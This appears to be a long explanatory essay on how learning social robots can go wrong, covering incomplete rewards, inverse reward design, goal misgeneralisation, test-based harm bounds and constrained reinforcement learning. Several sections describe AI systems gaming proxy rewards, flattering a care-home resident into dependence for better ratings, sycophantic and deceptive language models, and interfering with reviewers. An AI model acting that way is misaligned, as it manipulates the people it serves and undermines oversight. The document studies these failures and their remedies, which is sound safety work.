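A hypothetical reception robot has 100 minutes to divide between greeting new visitors (a minutes) and helping people who are lost (b minutes). Each extra minute of either activity adds less value than the last, so we can model the true value as √a + √b. The reward counts only the minutes spent greeting. If the robot starts with 50 minutes for each activity, the true value is √50 + √50 ≈ 14.1. Maximising the reward moves all 100 minutes to greeting, which doubles the reward but lowers the true value by 29%, to √100 + √0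 = 10.

Most of this loss comes late. With 80 minutes of greetings and 20 of help, the true value is still 13.4. With 99 and 1, it is 10.95, and losing the last minute of help lowers it by almost a full point. If the robot had started with only 10 minutes of greetings, the true value would first have risen from 12.6 to 14.1. Designers testing it then would have seen the reward and the true value rise together and might have concluded that the reward was sound.

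The second theorem goes further by showing that the true value can fall without limit, but it needs stronger assumptions. Changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or very bad, a condition mathematicians call compactness. At least one omitted attribute must also be able to fall far enough to cause such a loss. The reception robot does not meet this second requirement because nobody can spend less than zero minutes helping, so the loss stops at 10.

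In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth argues that compactness is the wrong condition. It excludes every case in which there is a limit to how bad things can get, although incomplete rewards can clearly do harm in such cases. Even when compactness holds, a lower limit on the omitted attribute may prevent any loss. Neth proposes a simpler condition, which holds when some omitted attribute is currently above its minimum and every possible world with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the present one. Maximising the reward must then eventually leave people worse off than when they started.

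The reception robot meets this condition if it starts with an even split, because no schedule without help is worth more than 10. It does not meet it if it starts with 50 minutes of help and 50 minutes of standing idle, because that schedule is worth only 7.1. Spending all 100 minutes on greetings would then be an improvement, even though nobody would get help any more. An incomplete reward can therefore still be useful when a robot starts out doing badly.

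Both theorems describe the long run, when a robot has pushed a fixed reward as high as it will go. NeurIPS's meta-review of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) lists, among the reviewers' concerns, how well the results apply to current real-world settings. That concern is reasonable for the social robots built so far. Sota could only choose among six styles that the researchers had approved, so at worst it would use the least suitable one. Pepper chose among four greetings and was still acting mostly at random when its training ended. Small sets of actions and short training keep such robots far from the extremes in the theorems, but designers remove this protection when they give a robot more actions and more practice.

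### A wave that earns nothing

A reward can also go wrong by including something people value only as a means to something else. Suppose people approve when a robot makes eye contact because eye contact often leads to a good conversation. A reward model may learn that eye contact is good in itself, and the robot will then stare. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves that, in a simple constructed example, even slightly confusing means with ends in a learned reward leads to severe misalignment. The example shows that this failure is possible, but does not establish how often it occurs in practice.

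Belo and colleagues dealt with this problem by setting the rewards by hand in SocialDQN, the network they trained on simulated people. Their robot earns 1 point for a successful handshake and loses 0.2 for a refused one. It loses 0.1 for a wave that nobody looks at and gets 0 for a wave that catches someone's attention. They chose 0 because a robot rewarded for waving might wave at the same person repeatedly to collect more points, which is the same loop that generous human trainers create with their praise.

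The robot can still learn to wave, because Q-learning credits a wave with any handshake it leads to. Suppose people notice half of the robot's waves. The robot then loses an average of 0.05 points per wave. Turning a refused handshake into an accepted one adds 1.2 points, so, ignoring discounting, waving increases the expected reward if it raises the chance of acceptance by a little over 4 percentage points.

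Other parts of the reward are less carefully designed. An episode ends with a handshake or after a maximum number of interactions, and if it ends without a handshake, the robot loses a further point. Normally, an offer gains points on average if more than one person in six accepts. On the last step, a handshake also avoids the final penalty. If that penalty is added to the one for a refusal, offering is the better choice whenever more than one person in eleven would accept. The reward thus makes the robot pushier just when a person has shown the least interest. If nobody wants to shake hands, the robot loses the point even if it leaves everyone alone.

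SocialDQN also receives the person's facial emotion as input, but the reward does not include emotion. The network can use an angry face to predict that a handshake will fail, but a successful handshake gets the same reward even if the robot makes the person angry.

### When the robot changes the people who judge it

The reception robot neglected something that the reward left out. A robot that learns from people's feedback can also gain reward by changing those people. Researchers call preferences influenceable if a system's behaviour can alter them. Social robots are likely to encounter such preferences because their work is to affect what people do and feel.

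Suppose a robot visits a care-home resident every day and receives a rating from 1 to 7. The resident gives brief, useful visits a 5. Long, flattering visits get a 4 on the first day, but the resident comes to depend on them and gives them a 6 from then on. With a discount factor of 0.9, brief visits have a return of 5 / (1 − 0.9) = 50. Flattering visits have a return of 4 + 0.9 × 6 / (1 − 0.9) = 58, so a robot that maximises its return will flatter. With a discount factor of 0.5, both options have a return of 10. With a lower discount factor, the robot keeps its visits brief.

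Counting future ratings usually makes a robot more capable, but here it also rewards the robot for making the resident dependent. A bandit that counts only today's rating lacks this incentive, although it could still learn flattery that works within a single visit.

More accurate ratings would not solve the problem. By the resident's original standards, the long visits deserve a 4 every day and are worth 40 in total, less than the 50 from brief visits. They are worth more by the resident's later standards, so someone has to decide which standards to use. Always using the earlier ones would be a mistake too, because a robot that coaxes a reluctant patient into daily exercise also changes what the patient wants, and the patient may be glad of it.

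The available evidence comes from language models. Neth describes models trained on human feedback that become sycophantic and deceptive because users like it, citing a 2025 study by Williams, Carroll and colleagues on manipulation. This matters for robots because many of them now use such models to talk. In the shopping mall, the bandit could change only how fast Sota spoke and at what length, but a robot that learned what to say from ratings could also become sycophantic and deceptive. Its childlike face and friendly voice could make this behaviour more effective.

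One of the rewards in *Socially aware navigation for mobile robots* might offer some protection. It gives the robot more points when people's situations are more varied several steps later, which encourages the robot to consider how people will react over time. A care-home robot with a similar reward would lose points if the resident began to spend their days just waiting for its next visit. But the designers would have to decide which kinds of variety matter, and they could leave some out of this reward too.

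### Treating the reward as a clue

Designers rarely mean a reward literally. When they give a robot 1 point for a handshake, they are thinking of the places where they expect it to work. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), by Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, therefore has the robot treat the written reward as evidence about what the designers want. The robot infers which goals would have made that reward a sensible choice in the setting the designers had in mind.

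Suppose a greeting robot trained in a cafeteria now works in a hospital, where some people have a drip in their arm. It considers two goals equally likely. Either handshakes are always worth 1 point, or they are worth 1 point in general but −5 with a patient on a drip. The cafeteria had no such patients, so designers with either goal would have written the same reward, and the robot can't tell from that reward which goal is right. A handshake with the patient has an expected value of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2, so the robot should wait, although a robot that took the reward literally would hold out its hand.

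Now suppose the training had taken place in a hospital, and that designers who cared about drips would have mentioned them nine times out of ten. Because the designers did not mention drips, the probability that handshakes harm these patients falls from 0.5 to 0.05 / 0.55, or about 9%. The expected value of a handshake rises to 0.45, so the robot can offer one.

This approach makes a robot cautious in situations its designers did not anticipate, which is where an incomplete reward does the most damage. The approach still needs a list of possible goals. If nobody includes the goal of protecting people with drips, the robot cannot take it into account. If the list is too long, the robot may find that every action in a new situation could conflict with some goal, and do nothing.

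### Adding measures and revising the reward

Combining several signals makes it harder for a robot to succeed on one measure by neglecting the rest. Song and colleagues propose testing a reward that combines visitors' satisfaction with the length of the conversation. If a reward averages two success rates, a speaking style that succeeds 90% of the time on one measure and 10% on the other scores 50%, the same as a style that succeeds half the time on both. A designer who wants to avoid poor results on either measure can instead reward the lower of the two rates, which is 10% for the first style and 50% for the second.

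Adding measures to a reward does not help with behaviour that none of them covers. Sota could get high ratings, long conversations and polite goodbyes while sending everyone to the wrong floor. Neth makes the same point about sets of proxies in general. Attributes are often missing from a reward because nobody can measure them.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse two other remedies. In the first, the robot must leave every attribute omitted from the reward as it found it. If the reception robot starts with 50 minutes of help and 50 idle minutes, it can fill the idle time with greetings but can't reduce the help. It ends with 50 minutes of each, for a true value of 14.1. This works even though the reward doesn't include help. However, the robot has to know which attributes to leave alone, and a list of everything that people in a building care about is as hard to write as a complete reward.

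The second remedy is to revise the reward at regular intervals, so that it always counts the attributes that matter most at the time. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this improves the true value step by step if the robot wastes no resources, people can tell which attributes currently matter most, and the robot changes the world slowly compared with how often people carry out reviews. The robot must also not interfere with the reviews, for example by flattering its reviewers.

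Neth objects that people who could measure every attribute well enough to do this would hardly need an incomplete reward. Neth proposes instead that people let the robot increase its reward for a while, stop it when things start to get worse, and try a better reward. To do so, they only need to know whether the true value is rising or falling. For the reception robot, stopping at 80 minutes of greetings instead of 100 would avoid more than four-fifths of the loss. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) cites several other works on limiting how hard a system pursues a flawed objective.

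It can be hard to tell even whether a robot's behaviour is getting better or worse. Some harm appears late, as when a care-home resident slowly becomes dependent, and some changes have nothing to do with the robot. In the shopping mall, Sota's fast, concise speech earned a high rating in 6 of 16 encounters while it was learning from ratings, but in 56 of 76 in a trial, held mainly on holidays, where it used all the styles equally. The researchers noted that the two trials had different visitors, who also behaved differently. A designer who saw ratings fall from one week to the next could not tell from the ratings alone whether the robot or the crowd had changed. Running a second robot with a fixed policy at the same time would help to separate the two, provided that both robots met similar people.

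## How far can anyone predict what the robot will do?

When designers switch off a robot's learning, its policy is frozen, which gives them something stable to compare with a changing crowd. Freezing the policy also makes the robot easier to predict, though how much easier depends on what they want to predict.

Someone can find out what a frozen policy does in a particular situation by putting the robot there and watching. Predicting what it will do in a situation nobody has tried is harder, because the prediction depends on an assumption about how the network generalises. Predicting what the robot will do after another month of learning is hardest, because that also requires forecasting whom it will meet, how those people will react, and how the experience will change the network's weights.

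### Running the same policy twice

In software, a frozen deep Q-network is completely predictable, because it applies the same arithmetic to the same image every time. Even training can be repeatable. In *GzDRL*, Haridevan, Kang and Shan (2026) ran the training of a simulated drone to hover five times with the same random seed, the number that starts a program's random number generator. All five runs produced identical networks.

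This worked because the policy and the simulator ran as one program, so each action took effect at the next step of the simulated physics. When the researchers connected the two through ROS 2, software that passes messages between the parts of a robot, the delays varied, and 100 runs from the same starting point diverged. Pepper's wireless link to its network was a similar weak point.

A physical robot never meets exactly the same situation twice. Cowling (2026), in *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, measured how much this matters with a cheap robot arm that had to put a green ball in a basket. Its policies had learned by imitation, not from reward, but the same test works on any frozen policy. In 12 pairs of tests, Cowling ran a policy twice on the same ten arrangements of balls, and the outcome changed in 40 of 120 cases. If each attempt had succeeded independently at the policy's average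 rate, about 44 outcomes would have changed. One success with an arrangement was therefore weak evidence that the arm would succeed with it again. The re-tested policies build their movements from random noise, which probably explains some of the variation.

Pepper's choices are least stable when its estimates for two actions are nearly equal. When the visitor was photographing it, its estimate for looking was only slightly higher than for waiting, so slightly different light might have changed the action. In such cases, designers can predict how often a robot will make each choice, but not what it will do on a given occasion.

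### Random actions while the robot learns

Designers deliberately add randomness so that the robot explores. Under the epsilon-greedy rule, with ε at 0.1 and four actions, a robot that rates handshakes lowest will still offer one in about 2.5% of its steps. The designer sets this rate, but nobody can predict which steps those will be.

Akalin and Loutfi also describe Boltzmann exploration, in which a robot is less likely to choose actions with lower estimates. Each action's probability is proportional to exp(Q/T), where Q is the action's estimate and T is a temperature set by the designer. Pepper's estimates for the photographer were 0.28 for looking, 0.26 for waiting, 0.24 for a handshake and 0.21 for waving. With T at 0.01, a robot with these estimates would look 87% of the time, wait 12%, offer a handshake 1.6% and wave less than 0.1%. With T at 0.1, it would wave 17% of the time.

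Knowing how often a robot explores is little help to the person in front of it. Lycklama à Nijeholt (2023), in *Is human-in-the-loop reinforcement learning enhanced if the robot emotes its learning progress?*, notes that exploration can confuse users because the robot doesn't take the best action it knows. A robot that stops exploring too early can be just as confusing, because it keeps choosing a poor action. Freezing the policy ends the random actions but also stops the robot from correcting its mistakes.

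### One training procedure, several different robots

Haridevan and colleagues also trained five networks that differed only in their random seeds. The trained networks all differed, and the standard deviation of their final returns was 7% of the average.

Models that score almost the same on recorded data can behave very differently on a real robot. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (2026) compares four copies of SmolVLA, a pretrained model that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. All four learned from the same 200 demonstrations. Their errors in predicting the movements in recordings kept out of training differed by about 1%. On the real arm, one copy started moving in 2 of ten runs, and the others in 3, 6 and 10.

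In reinforcement learning, early luck also affects what the policy practises later. Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated robot arm to insert a peg into a hole and found that different random seeds could produce substantially different behaviour. Some policies turned the peg round by dropping it above the hole and grasping it again. This worked in simulation but needed precise timing, so it often failed on the real arm. The researchers therefore trained several policies, added noise to their actions, and kept the one that still succeeded most often. This test was a good guide to performance on the real robot.

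Variation between runs also makes it harder to find out what a reward does. *Why2Speak* (2026) compares two rewards with three training runs each. Under the same reward, one measure of behaviour was 0.046, −0.070 and 0.110, and results varied more between runs than between rewards. Qureshi and colleagues trained one network for each of their five handshake penalties, so chance may explain some of the differences in Pepper's behaviour, although the overall trend matches the break-even arithmetic.

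Engineers can reduce this variation. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) tested three training methods for a walking humanoid, with three random seeds each, on a real robot that carried extra weight over soft ground. Every policy trained with one method collapsed, and the results of another varied from seed to seed. All three policies trained with the researchers' own method walked steadily.

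### From simulation to people

Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a robot was trained or tested in and those it later meets. The best-measured example is the step from simulation to a real robot. Yin and colleagues trained their arm with exact object positions, then trained a second network to copy the arm's behaviour from camera images alone and measured how often this network succeeded.

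| Task | In simulation | On the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Inserting a peg | 55% | 85% |
| Screwing in a table leg | 44% | 56% |
| Inserting a drawer | 84% | 15% |

Inserting the drawer looked easiest in simulation but was the hardest task in reality. The arm had to flip the drawer to insert it, and small errors in controlling the joints could ruin that movement. The arm did so well with the peg partly because a real run counted as a failure only if a person had to step in, so it could drop the peg and try again. It succeeded on the first try in only 22% of runs.

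A policy can also learn to exploit a simulator's faults. *Sim-to-Real Room-Mediated Object-Goal Navigation with ROS 2 and Nav2* (2026) cites navigation policies that took shortcuts through space a real robot could not cross. It also cites evidence that policies trained in a less realistic simulator can do better in the real world, so adding detail to a simulator may not fix the problem.

The gap between simulation and reality is wider when a robot works with people. In *Learning Robot Policies for Whole-Body Mobility Assistance via Dynamic Human Motion Generation* (2026), researchers trained a robot in simulation to help someone stand up. The real robot raised its arms towards the right place but did not reliably reach the height needed. A real person's shape, movements and soft body would differ even more from the simulation, so the researchers trained the policy further on five real demonstrations,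 totalling less than six and a half minutes. The robot then helped a participant to stand.

Simulators can use known physics to model how bodies move, but designers must write their own rules for how passers-by behave. Researchers also lack an agreed way to measure how much of the polite behaviour a policy learns in simulation carries over to real people. *Socially aware navigation for mobile robots* lists the lack of standard social measures among the field's main problems.

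### A goal that fits only the training situations

A robot can learn the wrong goal even if its reward is specified correctly. In goal misgeneralisation, a policy remains competent in new situations but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only during training.

The best-known example is CoinRun, a video game in which an agent runs through a level to collect a coin. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that the reward was correct, because the agent earned it if and only if it collected the coin. But in training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers moved the coin, the agent still avoided obstacles skilfully but ignored the coin and ran to the end. *Institutional AI* (2026) also describes a game in which agents used keys to open chests. They had trained with twice as many chests as keys, and when keys became plentiful they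 collected all of them, although half were useless.

Suppose a greeting robot trains in a cafeteria where everyone with time to stop comes in through the garden door. The rules "offer a handshake to people who want one" and "offer a handshake to people from the garden door" would earn the same reward, and testing the robot in that cafeteria could not show which one it had learned.

A few exceptions in training may not be enough to correct this. If 99% of willing visitors use the garden door and each handshake earns 1 point, a robot that greets people only at that door gets an average of 0.99 points per willing visitor instead of 1. Training that maximises the average reward may never close such a small gap.

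*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes training on regret instead, which is the best possible return in a situation minus the return the policy gets. For a willing visitor at the other door, the regret is a full point, so a method that minimises the largest regret has to deal with that case. The paper shows that, in its formal setting, approximately maximising the average return allows goal misgeneralisation, while approximately minimising the largest regret rules it out. In simulated grid worlds, existing regret-based methods were more robust but did not always find the policy the theory describes. The training program must also be able to generate a visitor at the other door.

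However, the goals that agents take into new situations are not arbitrary. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find a coloured shape, such as a red cross, in small mazes, then trained most of them on a second goal. The researchers tested each agent in new mazes with 276 different pairs of objects, recording which object it reached first. Some of the colours and shapes had never appeared in training.

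Researchers gave each object a score for each agent and used the difference between two objects' scores to calculate the probability that the agent would choose one over the other, as in the Bradley–Terry model. Scores fitted to three-quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in about 90% of the remaining pairs. Shape usually mattered more than colour, and agents that had moved on to a second goal still favoured features of the first.

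Brown and Young also built a model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history, without observing that agent. They fitted it to agents with one goal, and it then predicted the preferences of agents that had learned two. Untested behaviour can therefore be partly predictable, at least in mazes where someone has already studied many similar agents. Each agent came from a single training run, so the experiment did not measure how much the preferences vary with the random seed.

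### When the robot stops being new

Even if the policy stays the same, people's reactions to the robot may change. In *Robot-Initiated Social Control of Sedentary Behavior* (2025), a robot encouraged people to be active during breaks. In the second session, fewer people stood up immediately and fewer stayed active for the whole break. The novelty may have worn off, or people who knew the robot better may have felt less need to be polite.

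Some uses of a robot last longer than others. *Supporting Family-School Partnerships with Robot-Facilitated Home-Based Activities* (2026) describes a typical family that used its robot less as the novelty faded but kept up the core activities better than extras such as jokes and dances. One runner who trained with a robot pacemaker in *Will People Enjoy a Robot Trainer?* (2026) gave mostly stable ratings over five sessions, though the rating for fun dropped slightly after the first.

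According to *How Does Delegation in Social Interaction Evolve Over Time?* (2026), novelty effects are strongest just after people first encounter a new technology, which is the period that short trials measure. Most trials in research on navigation aids last only a few hours.

Suppose 50% of first-time visitors and 20% of returning visitors accept a robot's handshake. If 90% of the people it meets in the first week are new, 47% of its offers succeed. When only 30% are new, the success rate falls to 29%, even though neither the robot's policy nor either group's behaviour has changed.

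People also behave in ways that designers did not plan for. Pineda, Kushwaha and colleagues (2026), in *RoboCafé in the Open*, ran a talking coffee robot in a university building for 12 days, and 108 customers placed 148 orders. They had designed it to serve one main customer at a time, but people came in changing groups and placed orders back to back. The robot could not tell who was speaking. It used e-mail addresses to recognise returning customers, but these were unreliable, and the researchers had to identify people from video afterwards.

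### What learning theory guarantees

Learning theory tries to say in advance how well a program will do on cases it has not seen. Its best-known framework aims for rules that are "probably approximately correct", or PAC, which means that with high probability the rule is wrong in only a small share of new cases. In a standard version, a program chooses among N possible rules and finds one that fits all n training examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, that rule's error rate is at most ε if

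n ≥ [ln N + ln(1/δ)] / ε

With a million possible rules, an error rate of 1% and a δ of 5%, the program needs (13.8 + 3.0) / 0.01, or about 1,680 examples.

Marino and Tamburrini (2006), in *Learning robots and human responsibility*, argue that robot makers can't rely on such guarantees to certify how a robot will behave. The guarantees hold only if the examples come from a fixed probability distribution, their labels are correct, and the possible rules include a close approximation to the right one. In many tasks, nobody can check the last condition. For example, no one can write down the exact rule that a program should approximate when it learns to recognise tigers from pictures or to greet people acceptably.

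They also object that the guarantees leave out how bad the rare errors will be. An error rate of 1% may mean that the robot greets one visitor in a hundred a second too late, or that it swings its arm into one child in a hundred.

Testing on fresh examples does not avoid the problem either. Marino and Tamburrini point out that a good test score is evidence about future cases only if the test examples are representative of them. They think this assumption is as hard to justify as any inference from past experience to the future, a difficulty philosophers call the problem of induction.

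Later work has relaxed some of the assumptions. Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2018), in *PAC-Bayes Control*, found policies with provable limits on their expected cost in new environments and tried the method on a small drone flying among obstacles. The older theory also assumes independent examples, but in reinforcement learning each situation follows from the one before. Zitouni, Hennequin and colleagues (2025), in *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies*, derived a bound that allows for this dependence and is informative for modern deep methods on several control tasks.

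*Ergodic Control and Controlled Diffusion for Robot Learning* (2026) emphasises that even these newer guarantees depend on how the data are generated. A bound on expected cost also does not answer the objection about severity. If costs run from 0 to 1, a policy with an expected cost of 0.02 could behave perfectly 98% of the time and do the worst possible thing the other 2%.

### How many harmless encounters are enough?

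Testing can limit the rate of harm without any theory about the network. If a robot harms someone in a share p of its encounters, the probability of n harmless encounters in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the harm rate is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

*Physical AI* (2026) gives the upper bound on the failure rate as 13.9% after 20 trials without a failure and 5.8% after 50. After 600 harmless encounters the bound is 0.5%, so the robot could still harm up to one visitor in 200. Lowering the bound to 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 harmless encounters. Sota had about 117 encounters a day in the shopping mall, so the test would take about seven years there. If one encounter caused harm, the same bound would require about 474,000 encounters in total.

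Looser standards take far fewer trials to meet. *CORE-RL* (2026) calculates that about 45 episodes without a failure are enough to show, with 90% confidence, that a policy fails at most 5% of the time. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) finds that showing a failure rate as low as one in a billion would require about three billion runs without a failure.

Makers of self-driving cars have the same problem. *Certified Control* (2021) cites an estimate that the cars would have to drive 275 million miles to show with 95% confidence that they cause fewer deaths than human drivers. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) reduces this to 69 million miles without a death by combining the test results with earlier evidence of safety. A robot maker could similarly reduce the testing it needs by showing, for example, that the motors are too weak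 to injure anyone.

The bound holds only if the test encounters are drawn independently from the conditions in which the robot will work. *Physical AI* warns that robot trials may be correlated because they share a set-up or an operator. Similarly, 600 encounters with the same 50 regular visitors provide less evidence than 600 encounters with different people. Easy tests also add little evidence. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) describes miles on empty roads as having low value, and a greeting robot could easily collect similar harmless encounters in a quiet corridor.

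A good overall result can also leave the risk to a small group uncertain. If 2% of visitors are children, 600 encounters include about 12 of them. Twelve harmless encounters rule out only harm rates above 22% for children. Harm that builds up slowly, such as dependence on the robot, would not show up in any single encounter.

### Testing a robot that keeps learning

*Certified Control* adds that the statistical evidence from test miles becomes invalid as soon as engineers change the code. Learning changes a robot's weights, which matter as much as its code. Suppose a robot has 300 harmless encounters a day and retrains every night. However many years it works, the evidence for its current weights can never support an upper bound below about 1% on its rate of harmful encounters.

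Results from earlier versions still apply if each update changes the robot's behaviour only slightly. Someone has to show that the changes are small, which is hard because the network uses the same weights in many situations. Two robots that start with identical weights but learn in different cafeterias will soon have different policies.

Even knowing which experiences the robot will have may not be enough to predict its behaviour. When Brown and Young gave agents two goals that shared a colour or a shape, reversing the order of training could significantly change the agents' final preferences. But order explained only a small part of the overall variation, and a version of their model that ignored order predicted almost as well.

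### Looking inside the network

The maker of a learned policy can read every weight but has no short description of what the weights do together. Such descriptions can exist. For example, Brown and Young's model used 57 adjustable numbers, shared across 298 agents, to capture many of the preferences of networks with 4.8 million weights each.

An explanation is more useful if someone has tested it by changing the suspected cause. In Cowling's experiments, one kind of policy left the arm motionless in 106 of 110 attempts. In the demonstrations, the operator typically waited almost three seconds before moving, so the policy had probably learned to stay still. When Cowling cut these pauses and trained new policies, the arm failed to start in only 15 of 150 attempts. The explanation is incomplete, because two other kinds of policy learned from the uncut recordings and always started.

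Pepper's attention mechanism offered a more limited view. An engineer could see which parts of the image had the most weight, and might notice if the network relied on the garden door. But the weights would not show what the network detected there, or what it would do in a building without such a door.

Explanations for users have to be simpler. Akalin and Loutfi warn that showing a robot's internal policy to people without technical training may only confuse them. Lycklama à Nijeholt had a robot express emotions instead, in an experiment where 61 people taught a Nao robot three colours. In two of the three versions, Nao showed joy when the gap in its learning formula was positive and distress when it was negative. By this rule, the robot in the corridor would show joy at an accepted handshake (a gap of 1.07) and slight distress at a refused one (−0.03). Nao also showed hope when it expected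 a positive gap and fear when it expected a negative one, and in one version it named the colour it hoped for or feared.

The three versions differed very little in what the robot learned or how people experienced it. With about 20 people per version, the experiment could have missed a modest effect, and the task was simple enough that the teachers may not have needed help. Lycklama à Nijeholt suggests that emotions would be more useful in complex tasks where the teacher can use them to decide what to do next.

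### Principle or degree?

The evidence suggests that robots that learn are less predictable than robots with hand-written rules only by degree, though the philosopher Andreas Matthias has argued that learning machines are unpredictable in principle. A learned policy is a fixed calculation once training stops, and in a closed simulator even the training can be repeatable. Most of the uncertainty comes from what designers don't know about the people and places the robot will meet, and hand-written rules don't remove it.

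Learning adds its own difficulty because an engineer can read a short rule and work out what it requires in a new situation, but nobody can do this with millions of weights. Designers can reduce this problem by freezing the policy, limiting its actions and testing it where the robot will be used.

No amount of testing reduces the bound on harm to zero, and any forecast assumes that the future will resemble the past in some respects. The same is true of a lift or a human receptionist. How much uncertainty is acceptable depends on the job. A bound of 0.5% may be good enough for a robot that at worst offers an unwanted handshake, but it is far too high for one that lifts people out of chairs, so that robot also needs checks on its actions while it works.

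## What can keep a learning robot within limits?

An engineer can control a robot without predicting everything it will do. If a delivery robot's motors cannot drive it faster than half a metre per second, it will never run into anyone at two metres per second, whatever its network has learned. Knowing the top speed lets the engineer rule out some injuries without understanding the network's weights.

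Designers can limit a learning robot's behaviour at several stages, from listing its possible actions before training to providing a stop button that staff use every day. Each limit needs its own specification and holds only while that specification fits the place where the robot works.

### Before the robot meets the public

The easiest way to limit a learning robot is to give it a short list of actions that people have already tried out, such as Pepper's four greetings or Sota's six speaking styles. Learning then changes only when the robot uses each action. Akalin and Loutfi found short lists throughout social robotics and suggest that this is partly because most social robots have weak onboard computers, so some of this safety may be accidental.

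The designers have to write the list of actions and test each one in the conditions where the robot might choose it. An arm swing that is harmless in an empty hall can hit a child standing beside the robot. Testing actions one at a time also does not show how people will respond to a sequence of them. Each of Pepper's handshake offers was acceptable by itself, but people stopped responding when it made one after another. Four actions can form 4¹⁰ sequences of ten, or about a million, and nobody tests them all. The list also limits only the parts of behaviour it covers. The researchers had approved the speed and length of Sota's answers, but not the words, which a language model chose.

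Training a robot in simulation keeps it away from people while it is at its clumsiest. Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling*, trained a robot to cross a 12-metre square with 20 simulated pedestrians in it. They then ran the policy on a real robot without further training, only clipping and smoothing its output. Designers must first specify how the simulated people walk, and the robot may do badly among people who walk differently. Simulation also limits harm only during training and does not restrict what the finished policy can do.

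Designers of a robot that learns among people can separate interaction from training, as Qureshi and colleagues did with Pepper. The weights stay fixed while the robot is in public, so engineers can test each new version before anyone meets it. Akalin and Loutfi describe a stricter separation in experiments with a robot called Mini. For a set period, Mini went through all its possible states and actions while the learning rate α gradually fell. The researchers then set α to 0, so the estimates stopped changing.

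The designers of such a robot must choose how long it explores. If this period is too short, the robot keeps its early mistakes permanently. A robot that tries every action in every state will also try the bad ones, so it needs other safeguards while it explores.

### Learning with a budget for harm

Constrained reinforcement learning gives the robot two numbers after each action, a reward Rₜ and a cost Cₜ. The aim is to

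maximise E[Σ Rₜ] subject to E[Σ Cₜ] ≤ d

where E means the expected value over many runs and d is a threshold that the designers choose. For Yao and colleagues, the cost was how far the robot intruded into an area around each pedestrian. The area included the places where the program predicted the person would soon be, and it grew when recent predictions had been wrong.

The usual training method multiplies the cost by a weight λ and keeps adjusting that weight. If λ is 0.5, the threshold is 3, and the robot's average cost is 5, a program with a step size of 0.1 raises λ by 0.1 × (5 − 3), to 0.7. This change can affect whether the robot learns to take an action that brings 1 point more reward than usual but 1.5 more cost. With λ at 0.5, the action's net value is 1 − 0.75 = 0.25, so training makes the action more likely. With λ at 0.7, it is 1 − 1.05 = −0.05, so training makes the action less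 likely.

Designers have to guess how much weight to give an ordinary penalty. Soualhi and colleagues call such penalties a soft constraint, because they encourage good behaviour but don't guarantee it. In *Navigating the Proximity-Safety Balance*, Gong, Yao and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches on a simulated robot following one person through a crowd. Doubling the penalty for getting close to other people barely changed the share of runs in which the robot hit one of them (12.88% before, 12.80% after). Doubling the penalty for falling behind did not bring the robot any closer to the person it was following, and it raised collisions with people to 15.44%.

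The thresholds worked as the researchers intended. With a strict threshold for safety and a loose one for following, the robot collided with people in 8.80% of runs and lost the person it was following in 10.08%. When the researchers reversed the priorities, the collision rate rose to 14.24% and the rate of losing the person fell to 3.20%. A hospital could use settings like these to decide openly which failure it considers worse.

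The table compares plain reinforcement learning with constrained learning in simulation. The goal-reaching results come from Yao and colleagues, and the person-following results from Gong and colleagues.

| Task and crowd | Collisions, plain | Collisions, constrained | Success, plain | Success, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a goal, crowd as in training | 7.3% | 2.9% | 92.7% | 96.9% |
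| Reaching a goal, some people rushing | 25.8% | 12.8% | 74.2% | 87.2% |
| Reaching a goal, people in groups | 28.9% | 5.7% | 71.1% | 94.1% |
| Following a person, crowd as in training | 24.1% | 16.2% | 68.0% | 78.1% |
| Following a person, some people rushing | 35.4% | 22.7% | 61.6% | 70.6% |
| Following a person, people in groups | 46.6% | 32.6% | 49.4% | 59.7% |

The constraint made the robots safer without reducing task success, since a run with a collision counts as a failure. But in the crowd they had trained with, the constrained goal-reaching robots took 36% longer and travelled 25% further. When some people rushed, the constrained follower lost the person it was following in 6.7% of runs, compared with 3.0% for the unconstrained one.

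Part of the improvement came from giving the constrained robots estimates of how reliable the predictions were. When robots without a constraint received the same estimates, collisions in the familiar crowd fell to 5.9% when the task was reaching a goal and 20.7% when it was following a person. The constraint seems to account for the rest of the drop.

These collision rates are far too high for a hospital corridor. The formula allows them because it limits only the average cost per run. If the threshold is 3, a robot with no cost in nine runs and a cost of 30 in the tenth still meets it. The formula also limits intrusions, which make collisions more likely, rather than collisions themselves. Constrained learning therefore makes a robot more careful, but does not guarantee that it will never exceed a given limit.

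The policy that Gong and colleagues trained completed 7 of 10 runs on a real robot. They attribute the failures to moving obstacles that the sensors missed, errors in locating walls and other fixed boundaries, and a person who walked faster than the robot could drive. Changing the threshold would not have fixed any of these problems.

### How far away a moving robot must stay

A minimum distance can be a strict limit, and simple physics shows how large it has to be. Suppose a robot moves at 1 m/s, takes 0.2 seconds to react and brakes at 1 m/s². It travels 0.2 m before the brakes act and 1² / (2 × 1) = 0.5 m while braking, or 0.7 m in all. The whole stop takes 1.2 seconds. In that time, a person walking towards the robot at 1.4 m/s covers 1.68 m. The robot must therefore begin to stop while the gap between them is still at least

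0.7 + 1.68 = 2.38 m

Most of this distance comes from the person's movement, so the robot needs a much smaller gap if it stops sooner. At half the speed, it needs only about 1.2 m.

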